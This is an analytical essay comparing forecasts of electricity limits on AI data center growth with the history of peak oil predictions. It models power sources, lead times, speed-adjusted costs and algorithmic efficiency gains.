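The largest single site was at 946 megawatts in June 2026, and that figure is doubling every ten months. At that rate, if no site can get more than 5 gigawatts, the largest will reach that limit in 24 months, in mid-2028. If sites can get 20 gigawatts, it will take 44 months, until early 2030. A fourfold error in the estimate of available power therefore changes the date by only 20 months.

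If exponential growth continues, the date of the limit depends on the logarithm of the supply, which is also why Hubbert's dates were insensitive to his totals. Pessimists can therefore badly underestimate the supply and still name nearly the right date. Even if optimists find four times as much power, they delay the limit by less than two years.

Growth may not continue that long because sites may become too expensive. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion for 946 megawatts. At the same cost per megawatt, a 20-gigawatt site would cost about $760 billion, nearly as much as the whole industry is spending in 2026. The date calculated for a power limit therefore assumes that money won't limit growth first.

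Lead times have the opposite effect. The median US power plant waited 55 months for a grid connection by 2023, which is five and a half doublings if the largest site's power doubles every 10 months. At that rate, a company that started such a wait today to match the world's largest site would get its connection when the largest site was 45 times bigger. No one expects a site of more than 40 gigawatts in early 2031, but the calculation shows why companies competing for the largest site can't rely on new plants that must wait in that queue.

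The largest sites have used faster routes to power. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* lists about 1.3 gigawatts of generating capacity for Colossus 2 and says that only the older site next to it uses grid power. Even so, the record for the largest site more than tripled, from 278 to 946 megawatts, between when xAI began clearing land and when Colossus 2 took the record. Abilene took almost twice as long and never became the largest site.

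These calculations depend heavily on what is growing. The next table applies them to AI and oil, using growth rates from the earlier sections.

| | Doubling time | Delay if supply is four times larger | Growth during a 55-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest AI site, since mid-2024 | 10 months | 20 months | 45-fold |
| Electricity use of AI-focused data centers, at the 2025 rate | 21 months | 41 months | 6.4-fold |
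| The same, at the rate the IEA projects | 37 months | 75 months | 2.8-fold |
| US oil production, 1880–1930 | 8.7 years | 17 years | 44 percent |
| World oil production, 1977–2018 | 63 years | 127 years | 5 percent |

Oil supply responded slowly to price, but oil demand was also growing slowly. US production turned up six years after prices began to rise in 2003. At the world's average growth rate since the 1970s, production has to increase by about 7 percent in six years, and high prices can hold demand back by that much. At its recent pace, the largest AI site would grow almost 150-fold in the same time. If power supply responded as slowly as tight oil did, new supply would come far too late to sustain that growth.

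A 55-month wait for power is less of a problem for AI-focused data centers as a whole. At the IEA's projected growth of 25 percent a year, their electricity use would not quite triple in that time, and a utility can plan for that. Because the same wait is unworkable for the largest training site but only expensive for the industry as a whole, anyone who says that power will limit "AI" needs to specify which they mean.

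### Where the comparison with oil breaks down

Nobody who forecasts a power limit for AI expects the supply of electricity to fall. Hubbert's curve had to decline because it assumed a fixed total of recoverable oil, and his followers' largest error was to underestimate that total. Power forecasts don't depend on a fixed total. Analysts can count the turbines on order and the lines under construction, whereas oil forecasters had no way to measure how much oil later techniques would make recoverable. On-site gas plants do burn a fuel that depletes, but their developers have been held up by turbines, pipelines and permits rather than a lack of gas in the ground.

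The 2026 oil shock was a small test of how separate the problems of oil supply and AI power are. In April, Josh You of Epoch AI judged that a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz could slow data center construction and disrupt investment from the Gulf but probably wouldn't derail the buildout. The record for the largest data center site has kept rising since. The record-setting sites were already under construction when the war began, so this is weak evidence about longer-term effects.

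AI power forecasts also cover a much shorter period. Hubbert predicted a world peak 44 years ahead, which was long enough for the industry to invent new ways to drill. Most of the power equipment that will run in 2028 is already on order, so it is more reasonable to treat supply as nearly fixed over two years than over forty. But similar reasoning failed over seven years. UKERC judged in 2009 that oil production capacity was relatively inflexible until about 2016, and US production began its long rise the year UKERC made that judgment. Colossus 2 also went from cleared land to nearly a gigawatt in much less than two years.

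Over a short horizon, though, the surprises come from existing equipment. VoltaGrid's gas engines and xAI's converted aircraft engines were ordinary products put to a new use. A forecaster can look for such substitutes and estimate how many factories can make. Hubbert could not have done this for the combination of horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing.

Another difference favors the optimists. AI companies can get more electricity by outbidding other customers, at least while their share of electricity use is small. Oil buyers as a group could not do this, because peak oil was a claim about all the oil the world used.

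### What one failed forecast can prove

Some people use the failure of peak oil predictions as a general answer to warnings about limits. The blog post summarized in *Lessons From Peak Oil* uses it to argue against alarm about climate, population, economic collapse and AI, and proposes asking whether any such warning underestimates innovation or ignores incentives. The summary also includes the right objection, that peak oil may be a cherry-picked case.

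Laplace's rule for estimating probabilities from few observations shows how little one failed forecast should change our estimate for the next. If we start with no idea how often forecasts of a limit fail, and then see f failures in n independent cases, the estimated chance that the next one fails is (f + 1)/(n + 2). With no cases it is one half. One failure in one case raises it to two-thirds, and ten failures in ten cases raise it to 11/12. Peak oil forecasters got dozens of dates wrong, but most used similar methods and estimates of total recoverable oil that were too low for similar reasons, so their failures are closer to one independent case than to dozens.

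Someone who searches for a famous failed forecast will find one whether 10 percent or 90 percent of forecasts fail. If people chose peak oil that way, its failure is no evidence of how often forecasts fail in general, and the estimate should stay at one half.

Some limits in the oil record lasted for decades. US production peaked in 1970 and did not pass that level until 2018. An optimist in 1975 could have cited Illinois, where the seismograph had ended a long decline, and argued correctly that new techniques could do the same for the whole country, but would have waited 43 years for a new national record. The breeder reactor, the substitute Hubbert was counting on, never became standard.

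Computing has hit a power limit before. Processor clock speeds, the number of steps a chip can take each second, rose quickly until the mid-2000s. By then faster chips were producing more heat than cooling systems could cheaply remove, and clock speeds have risen only modestly since. A forecaster who correctly predicted that limit would still have been wrong to conclude that computing would stop getting faster, because chipmakers put more processors on each chip and programmers learned to divide work among them.

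## How to model price response, substitution and innovation

As with clock speeds, anyone forecasting a power limit for AI has to consider the ways around it. That means listing each possible source of power with its cost, its lead time and how much of it suppliers can build in a year. A small model can combine that list with the supply of chips and money. It won't give a reliable date for a shortage, but it shows which assumptions lead to one and how long it would last.

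### Several sources of power in one model

At any date, companies can run only as much computing as their scarcest input allows:

computing capacity = min(K, M/m, e × S)

"Min" means the smallest of the three terms. K is the capacity of all the chips manufacturers have delivered. M is the money companies can invest, and m is the cost of one unit of capacity, including buildings. S is the power supply, and e is the amount of computing each watt supports.

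Chip sales and spending give a rough estimate of how much new power AI could use in 2027. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Chips also get about 40 percent more efficient each year, so the electricity that new chips need grows about 1.8-fold a year. If the world's total AI capacity grew at that rate, it would rise from 30 gigawatts in late 2025 to 54 in late 2026 and 96 in late 2027, which means chipmakers would sell about 42 gigawatts' worth of chips in 2027. Companies may spend $1 trillion on AI infrastructure that year, which would pay for 30 to 42 gigawatts at $24 billion to $33 billion per gigawatt. Power for more than 42 gigawatts of new sites would therefore be of little use in 2027.

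The total power supply is the sum of what each option supplies. Each option has a cost per kilowatt-hour, a lead time and a maximum building rate. Buyers order every option that costs less per kilowatt-hour than the power is worth to them. An option supplies nothing until its lead time has passed, and then adds capacity no faster than its maximum building rate.

Hubbert's method is a special case of this model in which crude oil is the only option, technology is fixed, and producers extract oil regardless of its price. For oil, the model also has to cap total extraction at the ultimately recoverable resource, a limit that most sources of electricity don't have. A forecaster in 1998 could have added tight oil as another option, with a cost well above $20 a barrel and a lead time of several years. The model would then have predicted no tight oil production at the 1998 price and a great deal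 at $100.

*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) models power supply for data centers across the continental United States. The example below uses its costs and lead times for three options. These figures come from different regions, so together they don't describe a real site. The building rates are assumptions, and the rate for the grid lies between two estimates of all the data center capacity the country added in 2025.

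| Option | Cost per kilowatt-hour | Lead time | Assumed building rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 6 cents | 5 years | 8 GW a year |
| On-site gas plant | 15 cents | 4 years | 6 GW a year |
| Solar panels and batteries | 27 cents | 2 years | 4 GW a year |

All three are worth buying for AI. Newkirk and colleagues use a rental price of $2.40 an hour for an H100 chip, which draws about a kilowatt including its share of the server and cooling, so each kilowatt-hour earns about $2.40. If a site costs $24 billion to $33 billion per gigawatt and lasts five years, chips and buildings cost 55 to 76 cents per kilowatt-hour, which leaves at least $1.60 to pay for power.

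Suppose buyers order as much as they can of everything at the start of 2027. Suppose also that chips and money would allow another 5 gigawatts a year beyond the power already on order. These are the totals at the end of each year, in gigawatts:

| | Chips and money allow | Grid alone supplies | All three supply | Shortage with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2029 | 15 | 0 | 4 | 11 |
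| 2030 | 20 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| 2031 | 25 | 0 | 18 | 7 |
| 2032 | 30 | 8 | 36 | none |

A forecaster who counted only the grid would expect a 25-gigawatt shortage in 2031, lasting until about 2040. With all three options, the shortage peaks at about half that and ends in 2032. In both cases, no amount of money relieves the shortage in the first two years, because nothing ordered in 2027 arrives before 2029.

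In this example, price determines which options buyers use. If a kilowatt-hour were worth only 20 cents to them, they would not use solar, and the shortage would grow to 20 gigawatts in 2030. Many factories couldn't pay even that much. A utility's forecast of the power it can deliver at ordinary prices is therefore a poor guide to how much AI companies can get.

### What happened when oil forecasters added price

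Economists usually represent price response with an elasticity rather than a list of options. In seven models that the economist Carol Dahl surveyed in 1998, the short-run elasticity of oil supply ranged from 0.31 to 3.9, according to Brandt's review of forecasting methods for UKERC. The models probably covered different periods and regions, but Brandt points out that a spread of more than tenfold makes such estimates hard to use.

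The 2026 price shock suggests that even the lowest of these elasticities is too high for a sudden price rise. The EIA expects the Brent price to average 39 percent more in 2026 than in 2025. At an elasticity of 0.31, US production would grow by about 12 percent, and at 3.9 it would more than double. The EIA expects it to grow by 1.5 percent, which implies an elasticity of about 0.04, or about 0.12 if the growth it expects in 2027 is included. Producers may be holding back because they expect the price to fall again when the Strait of Hormuz fully reopens, so a lasting rise could have a larger effect.

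Long-run elasticities are larger, but hard to separate from everything else that changes over a decade. Oil use fell by more than a tenth after the 1979 shock, when the inflation-adjusted price roughly doubled. That implies a demand elasticity of −0.1 to −0.15 over a few years, though a recession caused part of the fall. Oil cost about $40 a barrel in today's money in the late 1990s and $69 in 2025, while US production rose from 1.8 billion barrels at its low point in 2008 to about 5 billion in 2025. Attributing the whole increase to price gives a supply elasticity of about 2, which is far too high because drillers also learned to produce tight oil more cheaply.

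US oil production has sometimes moved in the opposite direction from price. It rose between 1947 and 1970 while the real oil price fell, then fell between 1970 and 1985 while the price soared. Robert Kaufmann, an economist who tried to improve Hubbert's model, explained this by the cost of production, which fell for decades and then rose as the best fields were depleted. A forecaster who looked only at price and output would have wrongly concluded that high prices reduce production.

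In one of several attempts to add price to oil forecasts, Erickson and Spann (1971) calculated discoveries as the number of exploratory wells, times the share that found oil, times the average size of a find, and made all three depend on price. Their equations left out geology, so if the price coefficients had the expected signs, the average find would grow without limit as the price rose. Another economist fitted the same model to different data and got significantly different results.

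In 1982, Noel Uri kept Hubbert's equation but let the ultimately recoverable resource grow with recent prices and with time, as a stand-in for technology. Hubbert had treated the resource as fixed, which was the assumption that caused the most error in his world forecasts. Kaufmann objected that Uri's version set no upper limit on the resource if the price was high enough. Kaufmann's 1991 model started with a Hubbert curve and used prices and Texas's production limits to explain deviations from it. A later version replaced the curve with production costs and allowed a price rise to have effects that a later fall did not undo. That feature is useful, given that US production set a new record three years after the price collapse of 2015.

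Kaufmann's models matched past production far better than Hubbert's curve, but models of this kind tended to fail within a few years after the data used to fit them ended. Brandt thinks they fit closely because they had many adjustable parameters, but that they still left out many influences on oil production. When those influences changed, the fitted parameters no longer applied. Michael Lynch, an economist who normally defends economic analysis firmly, called the models' forecasting record "abysmally bad". He also thought they were biased toward pessimism, because modelers tended to include depletion but leave out the technological change that offsets it.

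An elasticity estimated from past data describes the options that producers had at the time. US data from before 2008 could not show how much tight oil companies would supply at $100 a barrel, because no one had yet produced tight oil on a large scale. A list of options can also be incomplete, but a missing option is easier to notice and add. A single elasticity would also hide the uneven response in the example above, where raising the price from 7 to 14 cents adds no supply but raising it from 14 to 16 adds 6 gigawatts a year once the gas plants arrive.

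### Counting the cost of waiting

Economic theories of oil depletion usually conclude that producers use the cheapest sources first, but AI companies often buy more expensive power because they can get it sooner. Newkirk and colleagues built a cost measure that accounts for this.

The researchers compared a grid connection with three kinds of off-grid supply: a gas plant with diesel backup, solar panels and batteries connected by alternating current (AC), and the same solar equipment connected by direct current (DC). For 4,317 locations, they calculated the hourly power needs of a data center with 100,000 GPUs, including cooling in the local climate. They then looked for the cheapest version of each off-grid system that would meet those needs in at least 99 percent of hours. Panels, batteries and chips all use DC, so the DC design avoids some conversions. It was 18 percent cheaper than the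 AC design on average.

The usual measure divides the lifetime cost of a power source by the electricity it delivers. Newkirk and colleagues add the value of the chips' lost time while the company waits for power:

speed-adjusted cost = (cost of building and running the supply + rental value of idle chips) / electricity delivered

They discount all three quantities by 7 percent a year. They count each hour a GPU waits idle as a loss of $2.40, reasoning that the owner could otherwise have rented it out. For 100,000 GPUs, that comes to $2.1 billion a year.

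The next table applies their formula to the costs in the earlier example, assuming one kilowatt per GPU and 27 years from the first order to the end of the project. Amounts are in cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Option | Ordinary cost | Added by the wait | Speed-adjusted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and batteries, 2 years | 27 | 43 | 70 |
| Grid, 3 years | 6 | 67 | 73 |
| Gas, 3 years | 15 | 67 | 82 |
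| Gas, 4 years | 15 | 95 | 110 |
| Grid, 5 years | 6 | 125 | 131 |

Each extra year of waiting adds 25 to 30 cents, more than the whole difference between solar and grid power. After adjusting for the wait, solar is therefore much cheaper than a grid connection that takes five years and slightly cheaper than one that takes three. In the full study, the DC solar system had the lowest speed-adjusted cost in 85 percent of locations. The grid had the lowest in the other 15 percent, in places such as East Texas and Georgia, where industrial electricity costs less than 6 cents and connections take about three years. When the researchers assumed that gas plants would take three years instead of four, solar's share fell to about 55 percent and gas had the lowest cost in 35 percent, mainly in cloudy regions such as the upper Midwest.

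Clouds matter more than average sunshine because the batteries have to last through the longest cloudy spell. Costs were 21 cents at a site in western Colorado and 61 cents at one on the foggy coast of northern California, though the two get nearly the same yearly sunlight. The same formula can be used to price reliability. Raising availability from 90 to 99 percent of hours saves computing worth about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is more than the increase costs at almost every site. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent wasn't worth the cost anywhere.

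The result depends heavily on the value of GPU time. At the median location, solar and the grid cost the same if an hour of GPU time is worth $1.61. That break-even price is below $1 in the sunniest regions and above $4 in some cloudy ones. Using the full rental price probably overstates the loss from waiting, because a company that expects a long wait can put off buying the chips and lose only the profit on them. If chips and buildings cost 55 to 76 cents an hour per GPU, the loss is $1.64 to $1.85, just above the median break-even price. Solar would still beat the grid in more than half of locations, but in well under 85 percent. This comparison is rough because those costs are for newer chips than the H100. The formula also gives an idle hour in the fifth year the same value as one in the first, although an H100 will be worth less by then.

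Developers have not made the choice the study suggests. Most of Stargate's off-grid capacity will run on gas, and Texas has permitted 26 gigawatts of gas plants for data centers. Newkirk and colleagues modeled large turbines, which have the longest queues, and left reciprocating engines for future work. Some companies have used those engines and portable turbines to get gas power in much less than three years. The solar design is also uncertain because some of the DC safety equipment is not yet on the market and the study assumes that developers can get land without delay. But the study leaves out the cost of grid upgrades, so it understates the cost of grid power.

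The study also describes the best choice for one buyer. If every developer made that choice, orders for panels, batteries and DC equipment would grow until a two-year lead time was no longer realistic. A forecast for the whole industry therefore needs to include how fast capacity can be built, as well as speed-adjusted costs.

### More computing from each watt

Better chips reduce the power needed for a given amount of computing, but only as fast as companies install them. Epoch AI reports that the newest chips' computing per watt grows 40 percent a year, which about doubles it in two years. A company that replaces a fifth of its chips each year would gain only about 8 percent in the first year. Even so, a data center that can't get more power can keep increasing its computing capacity as long as chips improve and its owner can afford new ones.

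Counting calculations can also understate progress. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore do about 1.8 times as much work for agents as a year earlier.

Algorithmic progress, which lets developers reach the same capability with fewer calculations, has been much faster than progress in chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many tests of AI models into a single scale and estimates the gain at about sixfold a year, while another estimate is about 3.5-fold. Two years from now, matching today's best model would take a thirty-sixth of the computing at the higher rate and about a twelfth at the lower one. A forecaster looking two years ahead has to allow for that threefold difference.

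On December 4, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released figures on its own training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, including some that were among the most capable in the world at the time. He adds that public estimates of their training compute have usually been too high. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that his colleague Sam McCandlish made the same points.

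Training Grok 3 took about 4 × 10^26 calculations and needed around 150 megawatts for 120 days. A run of 10^26 calculations on the same chips over the same period would need about 37 megawatts, a small fraction of the power at today's largest sites. Forecasts of the power needed for the largest training runs usually start from outside estimates of training compute, so some probably start too high. But there may be exceptions. In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov suggests that Anthropic's largest models did exceed 10^26.

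Smaller training runs have not reduced Anthropic's total demand for computing. The company spent nearly $10 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending has been growing about fourfold a year, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). Computing that a company doesn't need for one training run is still valuable for experiments and for serving customers. Forecasts of the largest training run and of total power use therefore need separate assumptions about algorithms.

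Algorithms may also improve more slowly if power is short. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that researchers find better algorithms mainly by running experiments, which also require computing. The long-run growth rate of algorithmic efficiency in their model is therefore proportional to the growth rate of experimental computing. They measure capability by time horizon, which is how long a human would take to do the software tasks that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. In the model, halving the growth rate of computing also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

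Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecast, which slows after about 2028. In that projection, AI agents would reach month-long tasks at 50 percent reliability in 2033 rather than 2029, and at 80 percent reliability seven years later than the earlier trend suggests. The evidence for the model is thin. It comes from two families of language models, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive. They also assume that AI researchers can't speed up progress without more computing. McCandlish expects roughly that kind of speedup as AI does more of the work on algorithms.

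Some algorithms also save little compute until training runs are large. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency by 10 percent in a small run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. If a power shortage stopped runs from growing, developers would miss some of those gains. Davidson thinks scale dependence probably has only a small effect on estimates of algorithmic progress, because companies seem to measure progress every few months, at close to the scale they are using.

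### Rebound

Efficiency also makes computing cheaper, so people use more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect. Its size depends on which cost falls.

If electricity makes up 10 percent of the cost of computing, cutting the electricity needed per calculation by 10 percent lowers the total cost by only 1 percent. For extra use to cancel the saving, that 1 percent fall in price would have to raise use by 10 percent or more, an implausible elasticity of about −10. Better cooling, which saves electricity without lowering the cost of hardware, is therefore likely to reduce total electricity use. Better chips may not, because they usually lower the hardware cost per calculation as well. If the whole cost falls in step with the electricity needed, an elasticity beyond −1 is enough to make total electricity use rise.

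Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, tested price and income effects by adding an AI sector to GCAM, a model that links the economy, energy and emissions. They calculated AI's electricity use as the amount of computing times the energy per calculation. When energy per calculation stays constant in the model, US AI data centers use about 420 terawatt-hours in 2030 and 830 in 2050, or roughly a tenth of the country's electricity.

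Changing the price elasticity from −0.2 to −1.2 moved electricity use by no more than 5 percent either way. Income elasticity, the percentage change in demand for a one percent rise in income, had a far larger effect. Raising it from 2.5 to 3.5 increased mid-century electricity use by about 150 percent. Kim and colleagues describe an efficiency-dominant regime, in which savings per calculation limit electricity use, and a demand-dominant one, in which growth in demand from rising incomes outweighs those savings. Demand becomes dominant only at a very high income elasticity if efficiency improves rapidly, but a more moderate one is enough if efficiency improves slowly.

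The distinction between the two regimes is more useful than the numbers. In the baseline, computing grows by only about 3.5 percent a year between 2030 and 2050, while the computing power of chips sold has recently grown by 150 percent a year. In the scenario with rapid progress, efficiency doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, and electricity use falls so low that the researchers call it implausible. Yet the efficiency of real chips has been improving slightly faster than that, and AI-focused data centers still used 50 percent more electricity in 2025. Demand for computing has been far higher than the model would predict from incomes and prices, so the model can't explain the industry today, though it may suit a mature one in the 2040s.

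### When a substitute arrives late

The history of oil supports the assumption that some substitute will end a power shortage in the long run, but it gives forecasters little basis for predicting when. Tight oil arrived years after prices began to rise, and the breeder reactors Hubbert expected never became standard.

In the three-option example, suppose solar sites need scarce transformers and take four years instead of two, so they supply nothing until 2031. The shortage then grows to 20 gigawatts in 2030 rather than 12, and a small part of it remains at the end of 2032. Solar's cost, building rate and eventual annual output are the same as before, but a company that had bought chips for 2029 would be in serious trouble.

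Brandt recommends estimating the limits of technical change instead of guessing which inventions will arrive. For oil, it is easier to estimate the maximum share of a field's oil that companies could ever recover than to predict the technique they will use. For AI power, a forecaster can ask how many engines existing factories could make at full capacity, or how much computing today's power supply would support if every chip were as efficient as the newest one. Forecasts for an invention that exists only in a laboratory should include a wide range of arrival dates and some chance that it never arrives.

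### Forecasts that can be checked

A range is better than a single date, but it has to allow for the chance that the method is wrong. In 1993, Hammond and Mackay forecast that Britain would produce between 15 and 70 million tonnes of oil in 2000. It produced more than 130 million. They had treated a temporary fall as the start of the final decline, when production had actually fallen because of the Piper Alpha platform disaster of 1988. Varying the inputs to their curve could not have produced a wide enough range, but using a different kind of model as well, or a list of the fields that were about to reopen, might have.

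The useful range also depends on how far ahead the forecast extends. Brandt thinks that models built from individual projects can forecast oil production reasonably well for three to five years, barring outside shocks. Beyond that, they need so many assumptions about future projects that they lose their advantage over simple models, which are accurate only to within about a decade. A similar division makes sense for power supply, because forecasters can learn a good deal about 2029 from orders, permits and construction sites, but hardly anything about 2036.

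A hindcast tests the method on a period whose outcome is known, using only what people knew at the start. For power, one could start in early 2024 with the plants, queues and equipment orders of the time and predict AI capacity at the end of 2025. Utilities' forecasts alone give about 6.5 gigawatts for the United States, but the real figure was probably around 15. The forecaster could add the portable turbines that xAI installed later in 2024 only if the same rule for finding options would also have added some that failed. The prediction should also be more accurate than one from a simple rule, such as assuming that last year's growth continues.

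Oil modelers seldom did this. In the 1980s, Stanford University's Energy Modeling Forum ran several economic models of oil supply on the same assumptions and compared their forecasts, but Brandt found no later check of which had been right. He also found no published comparison of curve-fitting with economic models.

Forecasters who combine several options need to account for shared bottlenecks. Suppose each of three power sources has a one-in-three chance of arriving two years late. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that all three are late is one in 27. If the only possible cause is a transformer shortage that would delay all three, the chance is one in three. The expected amount of power arriving on time is the same in both cases, but a severe shortage is nine times as likely in the second. Adding more sources does little to reduce that risk if they all depend on parts from the same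 factories.

Finally, a forecast should state what would show that it is wrong. The example above predicts a power shortage that peaks in 2030 and ends in 2032. It would be wrong if data centers with working power connections stood empty in 2029 because their owners couldn't get chips, since power would then not be the scarcest input. It would also be wrong if on-site gas plants ordered in 2027 were opening in large numbers by 2029, two years earlier than the assumed lead time allows. The price of a site with a power connection is a better test than GPU rental prices, since companies should pay much more for such a site when power is scarce and little extra when they are waiting for chips.
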